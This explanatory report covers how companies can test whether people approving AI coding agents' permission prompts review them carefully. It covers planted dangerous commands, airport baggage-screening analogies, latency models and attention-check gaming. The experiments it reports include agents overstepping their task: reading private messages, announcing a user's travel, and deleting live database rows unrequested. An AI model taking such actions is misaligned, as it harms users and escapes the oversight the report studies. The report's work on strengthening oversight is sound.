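Software can plant an error at a permission prompt by changing the command it displays. When the agent asks to run something harmless, such as the billing project's tests, the software shows a harmful command instead, such as one that deletes the members' records. If the developer approves, the software runs only the harmless command. If the developer refuses, the software records a catch, explains that this was a test and shows the real request. Planting an error in a pull request is riskier, because someone has to remove it before the merge.

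The test is fair only if the person can see what is wrong. If the prompt shows only the name of a script, even someone who reads the prompt carefully can't tell from it that the script contains a deletion. A company can check this by giving the planted request to a few people who know it contains a problem. If they can't find it either, other people's failure to catch it is poor evidence of inattention.

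The company also needs to count how often people reject harmless requests, since someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error. One simple score takes both into account:

Discrimination = catch rate − share of harmless requests rejected

A reviewer's score is the percentage of planted errors they catch minus the percentage of harmless requests they reject, so that reviewers can't score well by rejecting indiscriminately. A reviewer who catches 60% of planted errors and rejects 6% of harmless requests scores 54 percentage points, while one who rejects 60% of all requests at random scores zero. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that review scientific papers, includes an unaltered copy of each paper for the same reason.

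Programmers already test automated checks this way. In *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026), the person running the project arranged for known failures to be recreated to confirm that the corresponding tests would fail, explaining, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." A human reviewer's approval calls for the same caution.

### Planted weapons in airport baggage

Airports have tested human reviewers like this for at least twenty years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes a system that adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. This measures how well the security officers, called screeners, detect weapons. It also keeps them in practice, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Under EU rules, screeners who miss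 too many planted images must take extra training and pass a test before they go back to work.

Airports typically plant an image of a weapon in the scans of 1% to 4% of bags, according to *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025). Screeners press a button when they suspect something, and the system immediately shows them whether the item was planted. If it was, they inspect the same bag again without the image.

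Buser and colleagues analyzed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, along with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. A screener whose score on planted images was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it, so scores on planted images predict how well people detect real objects, though far from perfectly.

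### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

In August 2026, Anthropic released the results of the largest published test of this kind with an AI agent. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not which behavior the study measured.

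Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic compared it with what auto mode did with the same command. The two missing cells in the published results follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
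|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on their catch rate is only about two percentage points, so chance explains very little of the result. The design of the experiment might explain more.

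The testers had no stake in the code, and a tester who understood the command might have approved it because deleting files in a disposable environment does no harm. Developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed also said they pay less attention in isolated environments. People working on their own projects would probably catch more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. They may also differ from ordinary users. Anthropic calls them paid developers in its chart and testers in its text.

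Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because the experiment compared human review with its own product. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which helps, but the post doesn't list the commands or identify who chose them. It also doesn't report how often testers rejected ordinary prompts, so readers can't calculate a discrimination score. Still, the gap is very large. Even if the artificial setting had cut the testers' catch rate to a third of its usual level, people would normally catch about 41% of such commands, less than half of auto mode's figure.

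The catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3% of all permission prompts that Claude Code users reject in everyday use. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at a similar rate, they were barely distinguishing dangerous commands from safe ones late in a session.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this decline compares different people. The comparison is fair if Anthropic chose the command's position at random. Otherwise, the later group may have contained more people who click through prompts quickly and would have missed the command at any point. The post doesn't report how the position was chosen or how many testers were in each group. However, a newsletter from the Swiss research center CASRA (2018) cites a similar decline among baggage screeners, whose performance in a study of planted images fell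 after ten minutes when the workload was high.

Anthropic doesn't report approval latency, which is a missed opportunity because the experiment had a decision time and a known right answer for every tester. If the 143 people who caught the command took much longer than the 910 who approved it, latency would be somewhat useful as a sign of careful review. If the times overlapped heavily, companies would have good reason to stop relying on it.

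### Yan's experiment with unrequested actions

Also in August 2026, Yan tested permission prompts using a fictional day in which the task required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond the task. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%). They rejected only about 6% of the required actions, so they could mostly tell the two kinds apart.

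Their answers depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 (88.2%) let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven (20.6%) let it announce publicly that the user was traveling. Between 32% and 35% approved each of the other five actions, which included reading private messages and adding $12 of travel insurance. Excluding the phone call lowers the overall approval rate from 40.3% to 32.4%.

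Not all of these approvals are failures of attention, because someone may read the request for travel insurance carefully and decide that they want it. Yan told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, and classified an action as overreach if the task didn't require it, whatever the participant thought of it. A command that wipes a database is a clearer test of attention because hardly anyone would want to approve it.

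The study mainly tested whether people are better protected when they write rules in advance. Another 35 participants each set four rules, one each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could allow the assistant to act, forbid it, or make it ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions the assistant asked them about (66.8%).

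After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked overreaching actions 20.1 percentage points less often than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan assigned some people to the rule-writing group without randomization to increase its size, but the original randomized sample gave a similar result. The study can't show why the rule writers approved more overreaching actions. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, or they may have wanted the actions.

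In 56 cases, the assistant asked about an overreaching action after the participant had said it should never do that kind of thing, and participants approved the action in 24 of them. Participants reported feeling highly in control under every design, including the one that blocked the least. Asking supervisors whether they feel in control is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their catch rate.

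### Why the two catch rates differ

Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands, while Yan's participants approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | Anthropic | Yan, group approving every action |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Paid testers in a coding study | People outside the software industry |
| Requests to catch | One per session | Seven out of 18 |
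| What the prompt displayed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Preparation | Not told which behavior mattered | Questions about similar actions beforehand |
| Earlier prompts | 50 or more for some testers | 17 at most |
| Severity | Clearly dangerous | Often minor |

Questions that participants answered before the task may account for much of the gap. Yan asked them eight questions about what an assistant should do on its own, and five described unrequested actions, such as buying an optional extra or reading private messages. Six of the seven overreaching actions closely matched one of these five questions. The exception, the call to the airport, was by far the most often approved. That may be entirely because the call was fairly harmless, but the questions probably put people on the lookout for the other six.

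The frequency of errors probably matters too. Yan's participants came across an overreaching action every two or three prompts, so they had reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to everyday work and to the conditions in which baggage screeners miss things.

The wording of the prompts may have widened the gap. Understanding "Permanently delete an old work timesheet" takes no technical knowledge, while even a developer who reads a shell command can find it hard to understand. Prompt design also made a large difference in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

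Tiredness can explain only a small part of the difference, because even early in a session Anthropic's testers caught just 17%. The lack of real consequences doesn't explain it, since nothing was at stake in either study. Severity should have had the opposite effect, because people have more reason to reject a dangerous command than an unwanted insurance policy. Researchers would have to vary these factors one at a time to find out how much each contributes.

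### How many planted errors a score needs

One missed error reveals very little about a particular person. If someone's catch rate is c, their chance of missing n independent planted errors in a row is (1 − c)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on their catch rate is the value of c at which this chance falls to 5%:

Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Planted errors, all missed | 95% upper bound on the catch rate |
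|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |

Even a reviewer who misses all 20 planted errors may therefore be no worse than the average tester in Anthropic's experiment, who would do the same about 5% of the time. Scores in the middle of the range are less precise. If a reviewer catches ten of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 27% to 73%, so they could be a poor reviewer or a fairly good one.

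A group estimate needs far fewer errors per person. Anthropic planted only one per tester and measured the group's catch rate to within about two points. A company with 50 reviewers could plant 20 errors for each and get 1,000 results. These would be less informative than results from 1,000 different people, because one person's results tend to be similar. If the correlation between one person's results were 0.1, the 1,000 results would be as informative as about 345 independent ones, which is enough to measure the group's catch rate to within about five points.

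Baggage screening shows how many planted errors it takes to compare individuals in practice. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of screeners' scores, meaning the share of the differences between them that reflects real differences in performance and not chance. They found that an old formula from psychological testing, known as the Spearman–Brown prediction, accurately describes how reliability increases with the number of planted images:

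New reliability = k × old reliability / (1 + (k − 1) × old reliability)

Here k is how many times longer the new test is. In the first half-year of their data, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is generally considered the minimum for a rough comparison. Raising this to 0.9, the level ideally required for decisions that affect someone's job, takes a test 3.86 times as long, or nearly 360 images. By the last half-year, screeners caught so many of the images that their scores hardly differed, and a reliability of 0.9 would have taken 728 images each, more than any screener had seen.

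At the airport's rate of 2.9%, a developer who answers 100 permission prompts a day would see 100 planted errors in about seven weeks. Someone who reviews ten pull requests a week would need more than six years to see that many. Planted errors can therefore realistically score individuals only if they make many small decisions. For everyone else, they are better suited to comparing teams, prompt designs or stages of a session.

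### Objections to planting errors

People may learn to recognize planted errors instead of looking for real ones. Some screeners do notice that planted images look artificial. In a 2022 study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 such images, and about a third were unrealistic. For example, a bomb might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or a gun might lie on top of a small purse, where no attacker would put it. Of the images with loose items in a tray, 65% were unrealistic, compared with only 8% of the images of bags, so careful placement avoids most of the problem.

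In a follow-up experiment, these flaws made little difference to the scores. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, showed the same 600 images to another 83 screeners, with and without the planted item. Items at an odd angle to the rest of the bag were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. Items that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find than the rest.

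Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. Buser and colleagues found that screeners caught a larger share of planted images than of real objects in covert tests. A catch rate of 90% on planted images therefore doesn't mean that a screener will find 90% of real weapons. The scores remain useful for comparing screeners, because those who did better on planted images also did better in covert tests.

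This problem could be worse with agents. A real dangerous request often looks reasonable, like the one involving report.csv in Hossain and colleagues' study, while a command that deletes everything stands out. A company can vary how hard the planted errors are to spot, as *Auditing AI peer reviewers* does with errors graded as subtle, clear or blatant. It can also base them on past incidents to make them more realistic. Reviewers who catch the blatant errors but miss the subtle ones are probably reading, but may lack the knowledge or context to see what is wrong.

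Planting errors also changes the behavior it measures. People who know that some requests are tests are likely to read more carefully, at least for a while. Airports run such tests partly for this reason. A company that wants to know how people normally behave would do better to plant one unannounced error per person, as Anthropic did. A company that wants to keep its reviewers alert can announce the program and plant errors regularly, but the catch rate may not hold if it stops.

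Regular planting can be dangerous, however. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that nothing was planted. Similarly, a developer who rejects a dangerous command might dismiss it as another test and let the agent carry on. The software therefore has to show clearly when a rejected request was real.

The effect on trust is harder to assess because none of these experiments measured it. Developers may resent an employer that tries to trick them, or stop trusting an agent that appears to have asked to delete their files. Hsu and colleagues, who suggest this kind of test for banks, call for labor protections and safeguards against using the results to punish people. One reason for such safeguards is that reviewers can miss several errors by chance. If a company disciplined everyone who missed three planted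 errors in a row, it would wrongly punish 2.7% of reviewers with a 70% catch rate, or about 13 out of 500. Announcing the program, explaining each test immediately afterwards and reporting results only for groups would remove much of the reason for resentment.

### Later defects and reversions

A company could avoid planting errors altogether by counting the defects that people find after approval, or the reversions, which are changes that undo earlier ones. These are real faults with real consequences, and counting them requires no deception. But the count depends on much more than the reviewer:

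Share of changes with a defect found later = share faulty × (1 − catch rate) × share of missed faults that someone finds

Suppose 10% of the changes one reviewer receives are faulty and the reviewer catches 80% of those. Faults then get through in 2% of changes. Another reviewer receives easier work, with faults in only 1% of changes, and catches none of them, so faults get through in 1% of changes. The reviewer who catches nothing appears twice as good. Planting errors avoids this problem because the company knows how many it inserted.

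Later defects are also slow to appear and too rare to use for judging individual reviewers. If a reviewer approves 200 changes a year and colleagues revert 2% of them on average, the expected number of reversions is four, but chance alone could easily produce anything from one to eight. Some defects are never found. At the company He and colleagues studied, the reversion rate fell slightly while people were reviewing a smaller share of the code, which is hardly evidence that human review had improved.

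Anthropic used a similar outcome to compare manual approval with auto mode in real work. A model graded sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, rating the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

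This agrees with the experiment on testers and comes from people who had something to lose. But the percentages apply only to flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

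The two methods are most useful together. Buser and colleagues could trust planted images more after comparing them with covert tests, and a software company could likewise compare its teams' catch rates with the defects later found in similar code. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real operations. Nobody appears to have published that comparison for agent supervision yet.

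## Whether logs alone can separate rubber-stamp approvals from careful review

Planting errors to test reviewers takes effort, and many companies will be reluctant to deceive their staff. Logs of ordinary approvals would be more convenient because companies already have them, but they record only times, clicks and decisions. A company has to infer from these how closely the reviewer looked.

### Fast approvals and slow ones

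Suppose an agent asks to run a 60-word script that a developer has never seen. Adults read ordinary prose at about four words a second, so the script would take about 15 seconds to read, and probably longer because it is code. If the log shows that the developer approved it after one second, they did not read it in that time. A slow approval doesn't confirm that they read it, because they may have been away or distracted.

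A developer who approves a script within one second may have read it earlier, perhaps while the agent was writing it. Software can partly check for this by searching the session for the same text and calculating how long it was on screen. If the text had never been on screen before, and the developer had not opened the file elsewhere, a one-second approval is about the strongest evidence of rubber-stamping that a log can contain.

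Most approvals, such as a three-second approval of an eight-word command, are less clear-cut. For these, the company can only estimate the probability that the review was careful, and it needs a model of how long careful and careless approvals take.

### A two-group model of approval times

The numbers in this model are invented. The median time is 1.5 seconds for rubber-stamp approvals and 12 seconds for careful ones. Times in both groups follow a lognormal distribution, meaning their natural logarithms form a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.8. About two-thirds of rubber-stamp approvals therefore take between 0.7 and 3.3 seconds, and about two-thirds of careful ones take between 5.4 and 26.7 seconds.

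If the groups are the same size, an approval is equally likely to belong to either at √(1.5 × 12), or 4.2 seconds. A company that used this cutoff would misclassify about 10% of each group. For any other latency t, in seconds, the odds are:

Odds that an approval was careful = (careful share / rubber-stamp share) × (t / 4.24)^3.25

The exponent is ln(12 / 1.5) / 0.8². At three seconds, the last term is 0.32. If half of all approvals are careful, the odds that a three-second approval was careful are 0.32 to 1, a probability of 24%. If only a tenth are careful, the odds are one-ninth as high and the probability is 3.5%.

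| Latency | Probability of careful review if half of approvals are careful | If a tenth are careful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 3 s | 24% | 3.5% |
| 4.2 s | 50% | 10% |
| 8 s | 89% | 47% |
| 12 s | 97% | 77% |
| 60 s | Over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The columns differ most in the middle, where the result depends heavily on how common careful review is, which is what the company wanted to find out. If a tenth of approvals are careful, about half of all approvals slower than 4.2 seconds are still rubber stamps, because rubber stamps are so much more common overall.

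The last row greatly overstates the probability of careful review because the model doesn't account for distraction. Suppose 5% of rubber-stamp approvals follow an interruption, and these approvals take a median of 60 seconds with a log standard deviation of 1. If a tenth of all approvals are careful, the probability that a 60-second approval was careful drops from 99.8% to 27%. Starting the clock only when the window has focus removes some of these interruptions, but not those in which the person looks away from the screen.

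### Why more data does not identify the groups

A real company would not know the two medians or the size of each group. Software can estimate them by finding the pair of lognormal curves that best fits the recorded times. With the invented numbers and equal groups, a histogram on a logarithmic scale has two peaks. If only a tenth of approvals are careful, the histogram has one peak with a thick right-hand tail. The software can still estimate two groups, but only because it assumes that each is lognormal. A single group with a more lopsided distribution could produce much the same tail.

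Even a perfect fit doesn't show what the groups are. A developer who reads everything might take about 1.5 seconds to approve a familiar test command and 12 to approve a long new script. If their agent made only these two kinds of request, their log would look the same as the one in the model. More approvals would make the two curves more precise without showing which of them, if either, represents carelessness. To find out, the company needs some approvals that it can label by other means, such as planted errors or a sample of sessions with eye-tracking.

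Wu and colleagues used a two-group model to screen responses to their survey of developers. They had planned to exclude anyone who finished in less than 12 minutes, half the median in their pilot. But completion times for the 379 remaining responses from people recruited through social media and referrals seemed to fall into two groups, and two lognormal curves fitted them much better than one. A response that took 13.2 minutes was equally likely to belong to either group, so the researchers excluded everyone who took less than 13 minutes. That removed 251 responses, about two-thirds.

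The researchers couldn't check how many of the 251 people were careless rather than just quick. Excluding them is a reasonable precaution in a survey, because wrongly excluding a careful person loses one response. An employer who used the same method to decide who reviews carelessly would be accusing people based on an assumption about the shape of a curve.

### Response times in tests and surveys

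Education researchers have worked on a similar problem for nearly three decades. When a test has no consequences for test takers, some answer too quickly to have considered the question. Researchers call this rapid guessing. Survey researchers look for careless responding, in which people answer without paying enough attention. Neither can be observed directly. *Comparing Different Approaches of (Not) Accounting for Rapid Guessing* lists three substitutes: asking people how hard they tried, looking for odd patterns of answers, and measuring response times.

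The simplest time thresholds are fixed. *Cross-cultural adjustment to the United States*, for example, flagged anyone who averaged less than two seconds per question on any of three surveys. Other thresholds vary by question. *Changes in the Speed–Ability Relation Through Different Treatments of Rapid Guessing* uses 10% of the average time people take to answer the question, with a maximum threshold of ten seconds. This rule is deliberately cautious. In the invented model with equal groups, the average approval takes 9.3 seconds, so the threshold would be 0.93 seconds. It would flag hardly any careful approvals, but it would catch only a little over a quarter of the rubber stamps.

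Researchers can also set the threshold at the dip between two peaks in the response times, or by fitting two curves, as Wu and colleagues did. Either way, they need to check that the answers below the threshold are careless. In tests, they do this by comparing accuracy with chance. *How Do Test Takers Interact With Simulation-Based Tasks?* explains that people below the threshold should get about 25% of four-option questions right, while those above it should do clearly better.

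Survey questions have no right answers, so researchers check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other. For example, people who feel anxious usually don't feel relaxed. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, this relationship disappeared (a correlation of −0.04) when students spent a second or less on each question, which suggests that they weren't reading. Only 44 of the 33,626 completed questionnaires were that fast.

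Thresholds still misclassify many answers. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary Test* compared nine methods against reaction times, which indicate how fast someone can respond without thinking about the question. The methods misclassified 8.0% to 9.6% of answers from Finnish speakers and 8.7% to 16.4% from other participants. Reaction time is an imperfect standard because it probably misses people who glance at a question, realize they can't answer it and then guess.

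Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026), in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*, avoided that problem by simulating answers, so they knew which ones were guesses. In their harder scenario, a tenth of the answers were rapid guesses, with a median response time of about 0.7 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for genuine answers. Even the best possible threshold misclassified 6% of all answers. Nearly all of these errors were rapid guesses that it failed to flag, which means it missed more than half of the rapid guesses. The most accurate practical method, which fits two lognormal curves, missed two-thirds.

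Another method sets the threshold at the time when accuracy rises above chance. It produced a plausible threshold in 13.6% of simulated data sets that contained no rapid guessing. A company using an equally unreliable method could wrongly conclude that a team is rubber-stamping when it reads everything. The curve-fitting methods almost never made this mistake, but the simulated times had the lognormal shape that those methods assume, and real times may not have that shape.

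Simulations can also make methods for detecting careless survey answers look more accurate than they are. *Careless responding detection revisited* (Goldammer, Stöckli and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which detection rates were much lower for real people's careless answers than for computer-generated random ones. It also reports that response times worked very well in earlier experiments. But time-based methods rely on careless people being fast, as *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* (Ulitzsch, Pohl and colleagues, 2021) states. Someone who fills in a survey while watching television may be careless but slow.

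The problem is harder for permission prompts than for tests, for two reasons. First, researchers can set a latency threshold for each test question because hundreds or thousands of people answer it, but a particular command may appear only once, so a company would have to group requests by length and type. Second, people who guess on a test get many answers wrong, while people who approve everything are nearly always right because nearly all the requests are harmless. A company therefore can't validate a threshold with ordinary approvals and would need planted errors.

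### Better signals than time

Logs record actions as well as times, and some actions are hard to perform without reading the output. The signals in this table are ordered from most to least informative. The order is a judgment, because no published study appears to have compared the signals on the same approvals.

| Signal | Evidence for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting dangerous requests and approving safe ones | Baggage screeners who catch more planted images also find more real items | Dangerous requests are rare, and someone has to know which they were |
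| Comments on a specific problem | When Meta added a well-qualified reviewer to risky changes, people wrote more comments and the final code scored as less risky | A careful reviewer may have nothing to say, and an AI system can write the comment |
| Editing a command before approving it | Hsu and colleagues propose edit rates as a sign of real review but report no test | Few requests need editing, and some tools don't allow it |
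| Opening the files involved | Doctors opened the patient's record more often after alerts that recommended a medication than after purely informative ones | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Taking longer over long or risky requests | Hospital safety alerts stayed open about twice as long as other alerts | Long requests also take longer to load and scroll through |

Selective rejection comes first because a person who doesn't read the requests can't know which ones to refuse. A high rejection rate alone is not enough. For example, Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject far more plans than permission prompts, but this doesn't show whether they reject the right ones.

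Comments and edits are much stronger evidence of careful review than their absence is of rubber-stamping. A reviewer who writes that the billing function ignores refunds has almost certainly read the agent's work, and so has one who narrows a deletion from a whole folder to a single file. Reviewers who do neither may have read just as carefully and found nothing to change. This is a problem for Hsu and colleagues' draft scheme for banks, which uses edits and rejections as signs of real review. If an agent made no mistakes, the scheme would make careful approvals of its work look like a formality.

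Whether the reviewer opened a file is most informative when the prompt leaves out something they need, as in the setup.py example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. If the developer never opened the file, the log can show that the review was inadequate, even when the approval was slow.

Differences in latency across many requests are more useful than the latency of any single request. Someone who reads might take three seconds over a ten-word command and 20 over an 80-word one, while someone who approves by reflex takes about 1.5 seconds over both. But this comparison works only if the prompts have the same design. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the linked summary decided faster than people who saw the full log, but their shorter times were no sign of less care, since they answered slightly more comprehension questions correctly (82% compared with 77%, a difference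 that could be chance).

### Combining the signals

A company can combine signals by multiplying the odds. In the invented model, if a tenth of all approvals are careful, an eight-second approval has a 47% probability of being careful based on latency alone. If the developer also opened the script, and careful reviewers open scripts six times as often as careless ones, multiplying the odds by six raises the probability to 84%.

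That figure is too high because the calculation counts some of the evidence twice. Opening a script takes time, so it partly explains why the approval took eight seconds. If careful reviewers are only twice as likely as careless ones to have opened the script when both take eight seconds, the probability falls to 64%. To find the right multiplier, the company would again need approvals it could label as careful or careless.

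*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking approvals per hour, viewing time, how often reviewers overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. The other figures are hard to interpret without the planted errors. For example, a reviewer who handles 60 approvals an hour might be overloaded or might have simple requests, and their catch rate would help show which.

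### Drivers who learned the timing of the alerts

People change their behavior when they know how a system checks their attention. *Finding windows of opportunity* (2024), the study behind IIHS's report on Tesla's Autopilot, shows how this can happen. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed 14 people who drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month and had never used partial automation before. The cars inferred attention from slight turning forces on the steering wheel. If a car detected none, it showed a written reminder and a flashing light, then sounded alarms, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

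The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98% of which did not escalate past the first reminder. Between the first and fourth weeks, the rate of first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%. Drivers had learned to respond before the alarms began. Most did so by nudging the wheel, and in 126 cases they used a knee or another body part instead of a hand.

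Camera footage contradicted the escalated alerts, which on their own suggested that the drivers had become more attentive. In the seconds around a first reminder, the share of time drivers looked off the road rose by nine percentage points over the month, and the share with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 points. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after the alert stopped. IIHS's president, David Harkey, said that people will nudge the wheel if they are trained to think that this is what paying attention means.

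The sensor also triggered reminders when drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel. This happened in about half of the first reminders in which the driver's hands were visible, apparently because the driver wasn't turning the wheel enough.

The study was small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The researchers examined behavior only around the alerts, so they don't know whether drivers were less attentive over whole trips. The participants were also getting used to a new car. Mueller and colleagues still see some benefit in the reminders, because long periods of disengagement became rarer. But the results suggest that a response to an attention check shouldn't be treated as evidence of attention.

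### Minimum viewing times

A company might try to prevent rubber-stamping by disabling the approval button for the first few seconds. The closest test of this idea is in Persic-Beck, Goldhammer and Kroehne (2022). *Disengaged response behavior when the response button is blocked* studied a version of a German job-skills assessment in which the "next" button did nothing for the first two seconds of each question. The software recorded any attempt to click it during that time.

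The delay slowed careless answers but made few of them careful. When vocational students took the test with nothing at stake, they clicked too early on 816 questions and went back to work on the question in only 8% of those cases. In the rest, they moved on about three seconds after the first blocked click, on average. Among people who took the test to help them find work, early clicks were much rarer, but the share who went back was similar, at 10%.

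Blocking the button did help to detect carelessness, however. Someone who clicks a blocked button and then moves on as soon as they can is probably not reading, even if their total time is just above a threshold. The students did not seem to learn to avoid early clicks, but they had little reason to, because nobody penalized the clicks. Reviewers whose employer counted such clicks would probably learn to wait.

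A minimum review time can also make latency misleading. Suppose the company in the invented model has equal numbers of rubber-stamp and careful approvals, and it disables the approval button for five seconds. Without the delay, 93% of the rubber-stamp approvals and 14% of the careful ones would have taken less than five seconds. If these approvals now all happen as soon as the button works, they form a cluster at five seconds in the log, and only 13% of them are careful. A company still using the model that ignores the delay would give each one a 63% probability of being careful.

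Asking reviewers a short question about the request, such as which folder the command would delete, would make it harder to pass the check just by waiting. It would also interrupt them far more, so it makes sense only for the few actions that are hard to undo. Reviewers can game other signals too, by scrolling through files without reading them or having an AI system write plausible comments, and they have more reason to do so if their pay depends on these measurements.

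### Single approvals, individual reviewers and whole teams

Logs can sometimes show that a single approval was inadequately reviewed, most clearly when someone approves a long, unfamiliar request faster than anyone could read it, or approves a script without opening it. They can hardly ever show that a review was careful. In the space-capsule experiment, most of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis would have appeared in a log to have checked it thoroughly. Most single approvals should therefore count as undetermined.

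A company can learn more from many approvals by the same person, but only if it knows how long careful review takes that person. Suppose a reviewer takes longer than 4.2 seconds on 80 of 200 approvals. Under the invented model, about 38% of their approvals were careful, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. If this reviewer reads quickly, and careful review takes them a median of six seconds instead of 12, the estimate rises to 53%. Collecting 2,000 approvals would shrink the margin of error but not the gap between the two estimates.

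It is fairer to compare reviewers with their own earlier behavior on similar requests. A sudden drop in the time someone spends on long, unfamiliar scripts is a good reason to ask about their workload, but it doesn't justify disciplining them, because they may have started reading the scripts in another program.

Logs are most useful for whole teams, because a company can check them against planted errors. Suppose the company in the earlier example sorts its 1,000 results from 50 reviewers into three equal groups by latency. It can then estimate each group's catch rate to within about seven percentage points. If, in the fastest group, reviewers rejected planted errors no more often than harmless requests, the company can reasonably treat similar fast approvals as rubber stamps and track how common they are.

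Differences in reading speed partly cancel out in a large team, but a team that mostly approves test commands will still look hastier than one that approves database changes. The company would also have to repeat the test whenever it redesigned its prompts, changed which requests reach a person, or started rewarding people based on their latency.
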